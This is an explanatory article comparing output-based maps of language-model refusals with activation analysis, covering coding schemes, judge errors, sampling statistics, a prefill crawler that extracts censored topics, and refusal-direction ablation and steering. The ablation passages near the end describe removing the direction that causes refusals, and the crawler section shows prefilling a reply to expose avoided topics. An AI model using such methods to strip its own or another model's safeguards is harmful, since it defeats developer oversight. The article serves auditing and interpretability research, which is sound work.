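# Black-box maps of refusal compared with activation analysis

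## Refusal as outputs show it and as activations show it

A refusal is a reply in which a language model openly declines to do what its user asks. Developers train chat models like ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This training also produces unintended refusals, and some models avoid political subjects that their developers or governments find awkward. Regulators, customers and outside researchers therefore want to know what a given model will not do.

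Researchers can study a model's refusals from outside by sending it many prompts and building a behavioral map, which records what the model refuses or avoids, how often, and how the cases group. They can also work from inside, looking for patterns in the model's activations that accompany and cause refusals. The inside method needs far more access and labor, so whether the two methods lead to the same picture is a practical question as well as a scientific one.

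### From prompt to reply

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible continuation is. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. When a user sends a message, the software marks off the user's turn from the model's, splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

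vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers only add to the running vector, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a channel shared by all the layers, called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token position is an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a fifty-token prompt yields about 6.5 million numbers before the model generates any text.

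After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final residual-stream vector, LN rescales it, and W is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The product is a list of scores called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token more likely and a higher one spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

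Suppose a model can begin its reply with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. At temperature 1, the model begins to refuse with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles and the probability rises to 0.98. Ten replies at temperature 1 would include at least one answer about 72 percent of the time, even though the activations on the prompt are the same in all ten runs, apart from rounding differences.

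Real models do vary in this way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. Some of this variation came from outside the models. Labels still changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Larsen traced this partly to rounding on the graphics processors and partly to the judge, the language model that labeled the replies. Even so, an activation on a prompt should be compared with a refusal rate, which a single reply estimates poorly.

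### How models learn to refuse

After its initial training, a model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, adjusting the weights (the model's learned parameters) to make each token of the example more probable. If some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a mixture with about 5 percent refusals is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

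Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model samples its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For a long time the scoring rewarded a clean choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. Each reply receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A reply that clearly violates policy gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little. A reply that declines the dangerous part and offers a useful alternative can get a high reward. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal with redirection. This complicates behavioral maps of refusal, because a yes-or-no label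 fits such replies badly.

In both stages the training signal depends on text. Yuan and colleagues compute the reward from only the prompt and the final reply. The reward does not specify which internal computation should produce the refusal, and several may be able to.

### What an outsider can see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, as logits or log-probabilities. In the two-token example above, a grey-box auditor could read the 0.88 directly, while a black-box auditor would have to estimate it from repeated replies. White-box access gives the auditor the weights, and therefore every activation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) use "grey-box" more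 broadly, for any limited view of the inner workings, including some activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also report that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access.

Black-box auditors also use vectors, called text embeddings, which can be confused with activations. A separate encoder assigns an embedding to each text so that similar texts lie close together, and anyone can compute one for a prompt or a reply. An embedding describes the text, while an activation describes the state of the audited model as it processes the text. Two identical replies therefore have identical embeddings, even if the model's activations differed before each reply.

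### Refusal and other ways of not answering

Researchers who study political interviews have long distinguished overt evasion, where a politician declines to answer, from covert evasion, where the politician seems to answer but sidesteps the point. *EvasionBench* (2026) applies this distinction to company executives questioned by analysts. The distinction is also useful for language models, since refusal is only the most visible form of avoidance, which is any failure to give what the user asked for when the model could have given it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes deflection in replies to opinions posted on Reddit. Some replies made general remarks about how heated online discussions can become, while others restated the user's opinion without judging it or changed the subject with a question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025)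 uses "hard censorship" for error messages and stock refusals, and "soft censorship" for the omission of key elements. A slanted answer goes further than omission by responding to the question with an imposed narrative.

Studies of censorship in language models differ in what they count. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals and excludes selective framing, whereas *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, also counts omissions and vague answers. Two studies using these different definitions could report very different amounts of censorship in the same model without either being wrong. Developers also distinguish between kinds of non-compliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says the model should be a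 "transparent conscientious objector", meaning that it may decline but should not present a deliberately worse answer as its best.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed scheme for coding refusals. They base it on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers do with words, and code each reply in three layers.

- **Layer 0, the action.** The reply carries out the request fully, partly or not at all. Coders go by what the reply delivers, so a reply that announces a refusal and then does the task counts as compliance.
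- **Layer 1, the stated reason.** Non-compliance is bare if the reply gives no reason. Otherwise the reason is a claimed inability, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the request.
- **Layer 2, the wording.** The refusal is explicit ("I can't help with that") or left for the user to infer. Around it stand optional elements, some of which soften it, such as an apology or an offer of other help, while others blame the user.

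Suppose a user asks why the city canceled its tram line in the 1990s, and the true reason is that auditors caught the contractor bribing officials. The table shows four ways to avoid giving that reason, with the action code each would probably receive.

| Form of avoidance | The reply | Layer 0 code |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines to discuss city politics | Non-compliance |
| Deflection | It calls transit planning complex and asks what interests the user about trams | Non-compliance |
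| Omission | It explains the costs and the weak passenger forecasts and leaves out the bribes | Partial compliance, or full if the coder does not know about the bribes |
| Slanted answer | It presents the bribery finding as a smear against a farsighted council | Probably full compliance |

The scheme distinguishes finely among refusals but misses nearly all slanted answers, because they pass at Layer 0 and never reach the other two layers. That is reasonable in a study of harmful requests, but it limits what other studies can borrow from the scheme.

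Li and colleagues applied the codes to 3,200 replies, from 16 models given 200 harmful prompts each. In 77 percent of cases the model wrote a reply that did not comply, and in 21 percent it complied at least in part. Of the non-compliant replies, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 6 percent cited policy, 1 percent cited inability, and 23 percent gave no reason. Nine in ten were explicit, 55 percent offered other help, and 39 percent went on to provide some, roughly as safe-completion training would predict. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. It matched human coders on the action in 95 of 100 replies but agreed with them much less on finer points, such as whether a reply recommends a better course of conduct, so a behavioral map that uses the finer codes will be noisier.

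In another 2 percent of cases, the provider's service blocked the exchange and the user received no words from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 had the most blocks, at 9.5 percent each, and the open-weight models had none. A block looks like a refusal to a black-box auditor. But if a separate filter produced it, the model's activations may contain nothing corresponding to it, and the two maps then disagree because they describe different systems.

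### Three senses of "the same structure"

The claim that a behavioral map of a model and a map of its activations show the same structure could mean that they pick out the same prompts, that they group the prompts the same way, or that they point to the same cause.

**Agreement on prompts** requires a quantity computed from the activations that is high when the model refuses and low when it answers. An obvious candidate is how far an activation lies along the refusal direction, the vector from the mean activation on harmless prompts to the mean on harmful or refused ones. If this number tracks the refusal rate across many prompts, the maps agree on prompts.

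**Agreement on groups** requires both maps to sort the refused prompts into the same classes. Two maps can agree on which prompts are refused and still group them differently. For example, a model might refuse forty prompts, twenty asking for song lyrics and twenty for medical dosages. A single number that separates these forty from all the others is enough for perfect agreement on prompts, but if it is the same for lyrics and dosages, it provides no grouping. A richer analysis may still group the forty differently. If the model gives a bare refusal to half of each topic and an ethical reason to the other half, a map built from the wording would sort the prompts by whether the refusal gave a reason, while a map built from activations might sort them by topic. Knowing a prompt's group on one map would then tell the auditor nothing about its group on the other. Wording can also hide distinctions.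 In the study by Li and colleagues, 72 percent of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, although the prompts covered many kinds of harm, so no embedding of those identical replies could recover the differences among the requests.

**Agreement on cause** is a claim about what would happen if something changed. The auditor, working from outside, can change the prompts and see whether the refusals change too. The reason given in a reply is weaker evidence. For example, one reply in Li and colleagues' codebook, from the open model Zephyr-7B, attributes the refusal to an inability to write code, although the model can write code. The colleague, working from inside, can remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or add one (steering) and see whether the model's behavior changes as the behavioral map would predict.

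Refusals can form the same groups in a model's outputs and in its activations without having the same cause. Prompts about dosages share a vocabulary, so their activations may well lie close together whether or not the topic triggers the refusal. If every dosage prompt also asks for an exact figure, a model that refuses to give exact figures will produce the same two clusters as a model that refuses to discuss medicine. The same problem affects probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that a property correlates with the activations but leaves open whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses, for interventions to confirm.

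Similar behavior is also a poor guide to a shared cause. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used several methods to train the same base models to refuse, with largely matched data. Two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on written reasoning and one on pairs of better and worse replies, gave harmful answers to 4.3 and 3.8 percent of the prompts in one test set, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet their refusal directions differed throughout the network. On a second test set the rates were 36.6 and 18.8 percent, so the similarity on the first set was partly due to its choice of prompts. Different directions do not by themselves prove different causes, but the result makes it unsafe to infer a shared mechanism from similar rates on one test set.

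Findings about activations also don't establish how a model's refusals divide into types. A single direction might be a cause of every refusal, and removing it would then stop them all without showing how they differ. A direction that changes refusal when researchers intervene on it also need not be the only cause. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may represent refusal across many layers and components, and that a direction that steers refusal may capture only part of that representation.

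## Building a map of refusal from outputs alone

To build a behavioral map, a black-box auditor usually chooses prompts, samples several replies to each, labels the replies, computes refusal rates, turns the prompts or replies into text embeddings, clusters the embeddings, and names the clusters. Choices at each step can change the map even though the model stays the same.

### Choosing prompts and sampling replies

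The map can show only refusals that some prompt triggered, and the mix of prompts affects every average. In Larsen's experiment, the harmful prompts came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label. About 89 percent of the 112 prompts asking for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright prompts also had the highest compliance rate, at 46 percent, so leaving them out would have lowered the model's overall rates of instability and compliance.

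The auditor also chooses how many replies to sample and at what temperature, though some providers now fix the temperature. According to Anthropic's developer changelog, *Claude Platform* (2026), requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fail if they set a temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that the company removed the temperature parameter from its Python library in August. An auditor can still measure how often these models refuse at the default temperature, but not how their refusals change with temperature.

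Some requests produce no reply, and discarding them as technical faults can hide avoidance. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tests whether models give the same facts to users from different demographic groups. Of its 37,500 queries, 95 ended in errors despite up to five retries. About 71 percent of the errors came from one topic, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all of those came from two Mistral models. Random network faults are unlikely to concentrate on one topic, but errors caused by a filter might. The map should therefore record errors separately from refusals and answers.

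### Labeling the replies

A map with 200 prompts and 20 replies to each requires 4,000 labels, so auditors usually automate the labeling. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared this method with a guard model, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, on 50 hand-labeled replies. Phrase matching mislabeled no answers as refusals, but it found only 36 percent of the refusals. The guard model found 84 percent of the refusals but mislabeled 12 percent of the answers as refusals.

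Such errors distort refusal rates in a predictable way. If the true rate is r, the guard model's measured rate is, on average,

measured rate = 0.84r + 0.12(1 − r) = 0.12 + 0.72r

A true rate of 10 percent appears as 19 percent, and a true rate of 90 percent appears as 77 percent, so differences between prompts look smaller than they are. The auditor can solve the equation for r, but only if the same error rates apply to the model and prompts being tested. Fifty replies also give only a rough estimate of those error rates.

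Phrase lists work better when researchers fit them to each model. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers gathered each model's most frequent replies, checked by hand which were refusals, and searched all replies for the wording of those refusals. This step labeled about 72 percent of all replies as full refusals. A second step sorted the rest into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses separate phrase lists for each model, in English and Chinese. It also shows that a reply correctly labeled as a refusal may not be a refusal to discuss a subject. In the first round of data collection, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text it had to repeat. Counting all 166 as refusals to discuss a subject would overstate the number of such refusals by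 a factor of 2.6.

A language model can judge less predictable wording, but it needs a written rule. The rule in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) requires the judge to copy the words where a reply starts to decline, so that a person can check the label. Lectures, redirections and safer alternatives count as answers unless the reply also says that the model will not or cannot help. A statement that the model has no information counts as a refusal, even if it is honest.

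Two judges can produce different maps even when they apply the same rule. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 replies as refusals, partial answers or compliance. They agreed on 89 percent, but Llama labeled 87 percent as refusals and Claude 80 percent. Claude also labeled some identical replies differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and Claude's labels for the five replies differed on nine of those prompts.

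Providers sometimes label refusals themselves. When Anthropic's service returns a refusal signal for Claude, it can add an explanation and a category, either "cyber" or "bio". This saves the auditor from guessing the reason, but only for those two subjects.

### From refusal rates to clusters

For each prompt, the auditor divides the number of refusals by the number of replies to get a refusal rate. The list of these rates is the model's refusal profile. To find groups among the refused prompts, the auditor can embed either the prompts or the replies.

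Embedding the replies groups refusals by wording, which works poorly for models that reuse a template. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave bare refusals to 141 of 200 prompts and Llama 3.1 70B to 154, and each model mostly reused one sentence. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so their replies carry more information.

Embedding the prompts groups refusals by subject, but the audited model affects the grouping only through which prompts it refuses. The encoder determines which of those prompts lie close together, so two models that refuse the same forty prompts will produce identical clusters even if they refuse for different reasons.

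Which texts an encoder places close together depends on its training. For example, an encoder trained to bring paraphrases together may place a question far from its correct answer because the two use different words (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) shows that the choice of encoder also affects clustering, though it used 1,891 machine-learning papers rather than refusals. With the same text and later steps, an OpenAI encoder produced 31 clusters, while SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, produced fewer.

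The clustering settings mattered at least as much. Raising the minimum cluster size from 10 papers to 25 reduced the number of clusters from 31 to 12. When the researchers embedded a different set of fields from each paper, a minimum of 10 gave 35 clusters and a minimum of 15 gave only two. The silhouette score, a standard quality measure that compares distances within clusters to distances between them, was 0.58 for 31 clusters and 0.56 for 12, too close to determine the right number. In both cases, almost half the papers belonged to no cluster.

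An auditor can find out how much of a grouping comes from the encoder by clustering all the prompts, including those the model answered. Suppose 40 prompts about medical dosages form a cluster. The encoder would have grouped them however the model responded, so only the refusal rate within the cluster reflects the model's behavior. The model might refuse 30 of the 40 dosage prompts but only 2 of 40 in a neighboring cluster about exercise. Repeating the analysis with another encoder and other settings shows which groups are robust.

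In the last step, a person or a language model reads examples from each cluster and names it. The name is only a hypothesis about what the refusals have in common. To test whether the dosage cluster should be called "medicine" or "exact figures", the auditor has to write medical prompts that don't ask for exact figures and non-medical prompts that do, then see which ones the model refuses.

### A crawler for unknown refusals

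A fixed list of prompts can reveal refusals only on topics that someone thought to test. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had the models supply the topics. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler uses prefilling, in which researchers write the opening of the model's reply, or of the reasoning before it, and the model continues the text. If the opening introduces a list of topics to avoid, the model tends to complete the list. The crawler starts from a single generic phrase and repeats three stages.

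- **Generation.** The crawler picks a random term from those it has already collected and has the model list related ones. It keeps the first 10, because longer lists tend to contain repetitions.
- **Deduplication.** It translates Chinese terms into English, cleans up the text, and discards any term whose embedding is too similar to that of an earlier one.
- **Refusal detection.** The model writes six requests for help with each new term, and the crawler sends them back to the model as ordinary prompts. A term counts as refused if at least three of the six attempts fail because the model declines either to write the request or to carry it out. Refused terms become starting points for later rounds.

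The detection stage is necessary because a model may list topics that it discusses freely. At first the researchers inserted each term into a fixed question. This worked for subjects such as fraud, but it missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as incomplete questions or questions about the model's personal preferences. The researchers solved this by having the model write full requests.

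Chance can considerably affect the result of a test with only six attempts. If the attempts were independent, a term that the model refuses 20 percent of the time would still count as refused in about one test in ten, and a term that it refuses half the time would be missed in about one test in three.

To test the crawler against a known list of refused topics, the researchers used Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics the developers trained the model to refuse. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model, in many different wordings, what it would not discuss.

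| Type of topic in the training data | Topics | Found by direct questions | Found by the crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, misinformation, privacy and other safety topics | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Requests with no definite answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for unsupported functions | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 30 |

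The crawler found 30 of the 36 known topics, a recall of 0.83. That is the figure in the main text, but the abstract has 31 of 36, which would be 0.86. The main text also lists six topics that neither method found, so 30 is very probably correct. The baseline found 28 topics, a recall of 0.78, which the paper rounds down to 0.77.

The crawler found every topic the direct questions found and two more, but it needed more prompts. Two topics are too few to show that it is the better method, and Rager and colleagues call the two methods comparable on this model. Recall against training data is also an imperfect measure. Tulu-3 may answer some of the missed topics despite its training, in which case leaving them out was correct. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms.

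The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned for reasoning. When asked directly, the model named crime, self-harm and other common safety topics, but not most of the topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The crawler found refusals on Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and China's political system, among others. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 complied with requests on nearly all of these political topics, although all the models refused much the same requests about crime.

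DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, but it often left this reasoning empty when it refused. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and other replies, 96 percent of the refusals followed empty reasoning, but only 60 percent of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer replies that followed official Chinese positions. When the researchers forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

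They also compared the logit of a token that opens an apology with that of a neutral token, which requires grey-box access. The gap between the logits was on average 3.4 times as large when the reasoning was empty, and they concluded that empty reasoning makes refusal more likely. That follows only if the apology token had the higher logit to begin with. The three refusals in a hundred are easier to interpret and suggest that empty reasoning is mostly a sign of refusal and only occasionally a cause.

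The last model, R1-1776-70B, was a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove political censorship. Perplexity had checked it with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The crawler found ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the model refused when run with 8-bit weights, a compressed format that saves memory. With the original 16-bit weights, it refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. A behavioral map is therefore valid only for the version of the model the auditor tested.

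Deduplication never fully worked. The researchers labeled 154 pairs of terms by hand as duplicate or distinct and looked for a similarity threshold that would separate them, but no single threshold worked well. The encoder could place a term closer to an unrelated phrase at the same level of abstraction than to a more specific phrase on the same subject. For example, "financial crime" might be closer to "medical malpractice" than to "forged checks". A high threshold then leaves duplicates in the list, and a low one deletes real topics. Translation can also add errors. The published English version of Llama's list translates the Chinese term for Trojan malware as "horses".

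The researchers then had a language model group the refused terms into clusters as specific as individual dates, events or laws, so the number of topics on the map depends partly on that instruction. To rank the topics by sensitivity, they gave the audited model many pairs of topics and asked which topic in each pair was more restricted. The ranking was fairly consistent across random choices of pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but it reflects the model's own judgment, which may not match how often it refuses each topic.

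Rager and colleagues point out on their project page that the crawler finds only what a model can put into words. It could therefore miss a topic that the model always refuses but never lists. It also cannot show whether the developers intended a refusal or training produced it as a side effect.

The crawler never reads activations, but it needs slightly more than black-box access because the auditor must write part of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer prefilling when the study appeared. Anthropic did, but its Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support it. Anthropic also retired Claude Haiku 3.5, the only closed model in the study, that month, though researchers can apply for continued access. Auditors can still prefill open-weight models, which they run themselves.

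### Classifying the reasons for refusal

Researchers can also group refusals by reason instead of topic. In an early attempt, *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets, mostly of chatbot conversations and training examples. They used 16 categories in two families, based on whether the model should not help, for instance because of the law or someone's privacy, or cannot help, for instance because it lacks a skill or the event took place after its training. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and a human annotator checked each one.

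Four annotators independently labeled 501 of the refusals to test whether people agree on such categories. All four chose the same single category in 27 percent of cases, while in 10 percent their labels covered four or more categories. Agreement between each annotator and the majority ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately chose varied and unusual refusals, which probably lowered these figures. But many replies also gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. In those cases, the label describes the request and the annotator's interpretation of it, and adds little about the model.

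Von Recum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on text embeddings of refusals that a language model had written for the purpose. It matched the annotators' majority label in 52.47 percent of cases, while Mistral Large, the best of nine language models, matched it in 52.10 percent. With about 500 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the two methods performed about equally well. Both did far better than random guessing, which would score below 8 percent. The embedding classifier cost about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. A map built with either method would put nearly half of such refusals in a different category from the one most annotators chose. Current judges may well do better than these 2024 models, but they still cannot identify the reason for a refusal if the reply gives no sign of it.

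The list of categories matters too. Many refusals in the collection appealed to ethics, but von Recum and colleagues left this reason out of their scheme because it overlapped with too many others. Ethics is by far the most common reason in Li and colleagues' later scheme, so the two schemes would divide the same refusals into very different groups.

### Sampling error and unstable refusals

Even with a perfect judge, a refusal rate from a limited number of replies is only an estimate. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p and the auditor samples n independent replies, the standard error of the measured rate is

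standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model refuses a prompt half the time (p = 0.5) and the auditor collects 20 replies (n = 20), the standard error of the measured refusal rate is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. The measured rate will fall between 0.28 and 0.72 about 95 percent of the time. To halve the standard error, the auditor needs four times as many replies, or 80.

With a fixed number of replies, an auditor can estimate a topic's average refusal rate more precisely by sampling more prompts than by sampling more replies per prompt. Suppose a model always refuses half the prompts on a topic and always answers the other half, and the auditor can collect 200 replies. Ten prompts with twenty replies each give the average refusal rate with a standard error of about 0.16, because the repeated replies add no information. Two hundred prompts with one reply each reduce the error to about 0.035.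 An auditor who wants to compare individual prompts with their activations still needs repeated replies.

In Larsen's experiment, each model gave five replies to every prompt at each temperature. On average, the label changed at least once for 7.8 percent of prompts at temperature zero and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. These flip rates rise with the number of replies. If a model refuses a prompt 95 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one change is 23 percent with five replies and 64 percent with twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of replies are therefore not comparable.

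For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a smaller sample of replies gave the same label as the majority of all 20. With all temperatures pooled, a single reply matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time, the majority of three replies 95.1 percent, and the majority of ten 97.8 percent. When a single reply was compared with the majority of five replies at the same temperature, it matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the small samples come from the same replies that determine the majority.

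They are also averages over a set of prompts, most of which the model always refuses, and a single reply does much worse on borderline prompts. A majority label is less informative than a rate, because a prompt with 11 refusals in 20 replies gets the same label as a prompt with 20.

### Estimating what the map has missed

A model that never refuses a prompt in the sample may still have a true refusal rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no refusals in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 replies without a refusal, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. After 20 replies, the upper limit is about 14 percent.

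The rule applies only to what the auditor sampled. Three hundred replies to one prompt bound the refusal rate for that prompt at that temperature. One reply to each of 300 prompts drawn at random from a topic bounds the average rate for the topic. But 300 rewordings of the same question are not independent draws from the topic, so the bound they give on its average rate is too optimistic.

Topics that never came up at all are harder to deal with. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gauges them from the topics that came up exactly once. If an auditor has drawn N refused prompts at random and n₁ topics occur exactly once among them, then

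probability that the next refused prompt belongs to a new topic ≈ n₁/N

To see why, let pᵢ be the probability that a random refused prompt belongs to topic i. The probability that topic i is still missing after N draws is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected share of refusals in missing topics is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all topics. The expected value of n₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is nearly the same when N is large.

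For example, suppose 500 refused prompts fall into 60 topics, and 25 of them occur only once. The estimate is 25/500, so about one in twenty further refusals would belong to a new topic. The auditor may have found more or less than 95 percent of the topics, because the remaining 5 percent of refusals could all belong to one topic or be spread over a hundred rare ones.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the prompts are clustered. Narrower topics raise the estimate because more of them occur only once. A clustering method with a minimum cluster size of ten cannot produce a topic that occurs once, so the estimate would always be zero, however much was missing from the map. An auditor using Good-Turing has to keep the small groups and isolated prompts that such methods discard.

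A crawler's draws are not independent, because each round starts from earlier finds, and deduplication removes the repeated finds that the estimate relies on. An alternative is to run two crawls from different starting points and compare the results. If each finds 50 topics and 40 of these are the same, the second crawl has found 80 percent of the first crawl's topics. If it has also found 80 percent of all topics, the total is 50/0.8, or about 62. This total is more likely to be too low than too high, because both crawls find the easy topics and miss any topic that the model refuses but never lists.

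## Finding refusal in a model's activations

Researchers who study a model's activations usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, since no single number in an activation stands for refusal. They also assume that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction.

### The difference in means

To find the refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation at the same layer and token position each time. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector d, and dividing d by its length gives a direction r of length 1:

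d = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

r = d / |d|

Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as the subject of each prompt, and keeps what differs between the sets, including accidental differences. If the harmful prompts were all commands and the harmless ones all questions, d would partly point from questions to commands.

Some researchers sort the prompts by the model's behavior instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the difference between activations on prompts the model refused and activations on prompts it did not. If a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones, both methods compare almost the same sets of prompts.

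The researcher also has to choose which token position and layer to read activations from. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so only positions at the end of the request or later can reflect all of it. Chat software adds a few template tokens, called post-instruction tokens, between the user's message and the reply, and most studies read activations there. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama 3.1 8B. The best layer also varies. In the eight models that Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) studied in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, it lay between about 34 and 72 percent of the way through the network. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) uses the middle layer of each model and leaves out the five coordinates with the largest average size, which could otherwise dominate the result.

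In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for most later studies. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five of these tokens, such as Llama 3.1 8B, has 160 candidates. They kept the candidate whose removal best prevented refusals and whose addition best induced them, with little change in other behavior.

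Generating and judging full replies for 160 candidates would be slow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, describe a shortcut that uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply:

refusal score = log P(tokens that typically open a refusal) − log P(all other tokens)

In the earlier example, the model has two possible opening tokens and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2, so the score is exactly 2.

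### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along r, and steering adds a multiple of r:

ablation: h′ = h − (h · r)r

steering: h′ = h + αr

The dot product h · r measures how far the activation lies along r, and α sets the strength of the steering.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5), so h · r = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Ablation gives

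(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

and the new activation has no component along r, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A harmless prompt has the activation (2, 1), for which h · r is 2. Steering it with α = 5 gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), the same activation as the harmful prompt. Ablating it gives (0.8, −0.6), again the same as the harmful prompt. The two prompts differed only along r, so after ablation the later layers could not tell them apart at this position. In a real model they would still differ in many other dimensions.

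Ablation also overshoots in the example, because it sets every prompt's component along r to zero, while the harmless mean has a component of 1.4. An "affine" account of refusal measures the component from a reference point other than zero. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) lists the affine account as one of three descriptions in the literature, along with a single linear direction and a space of several dimensions.

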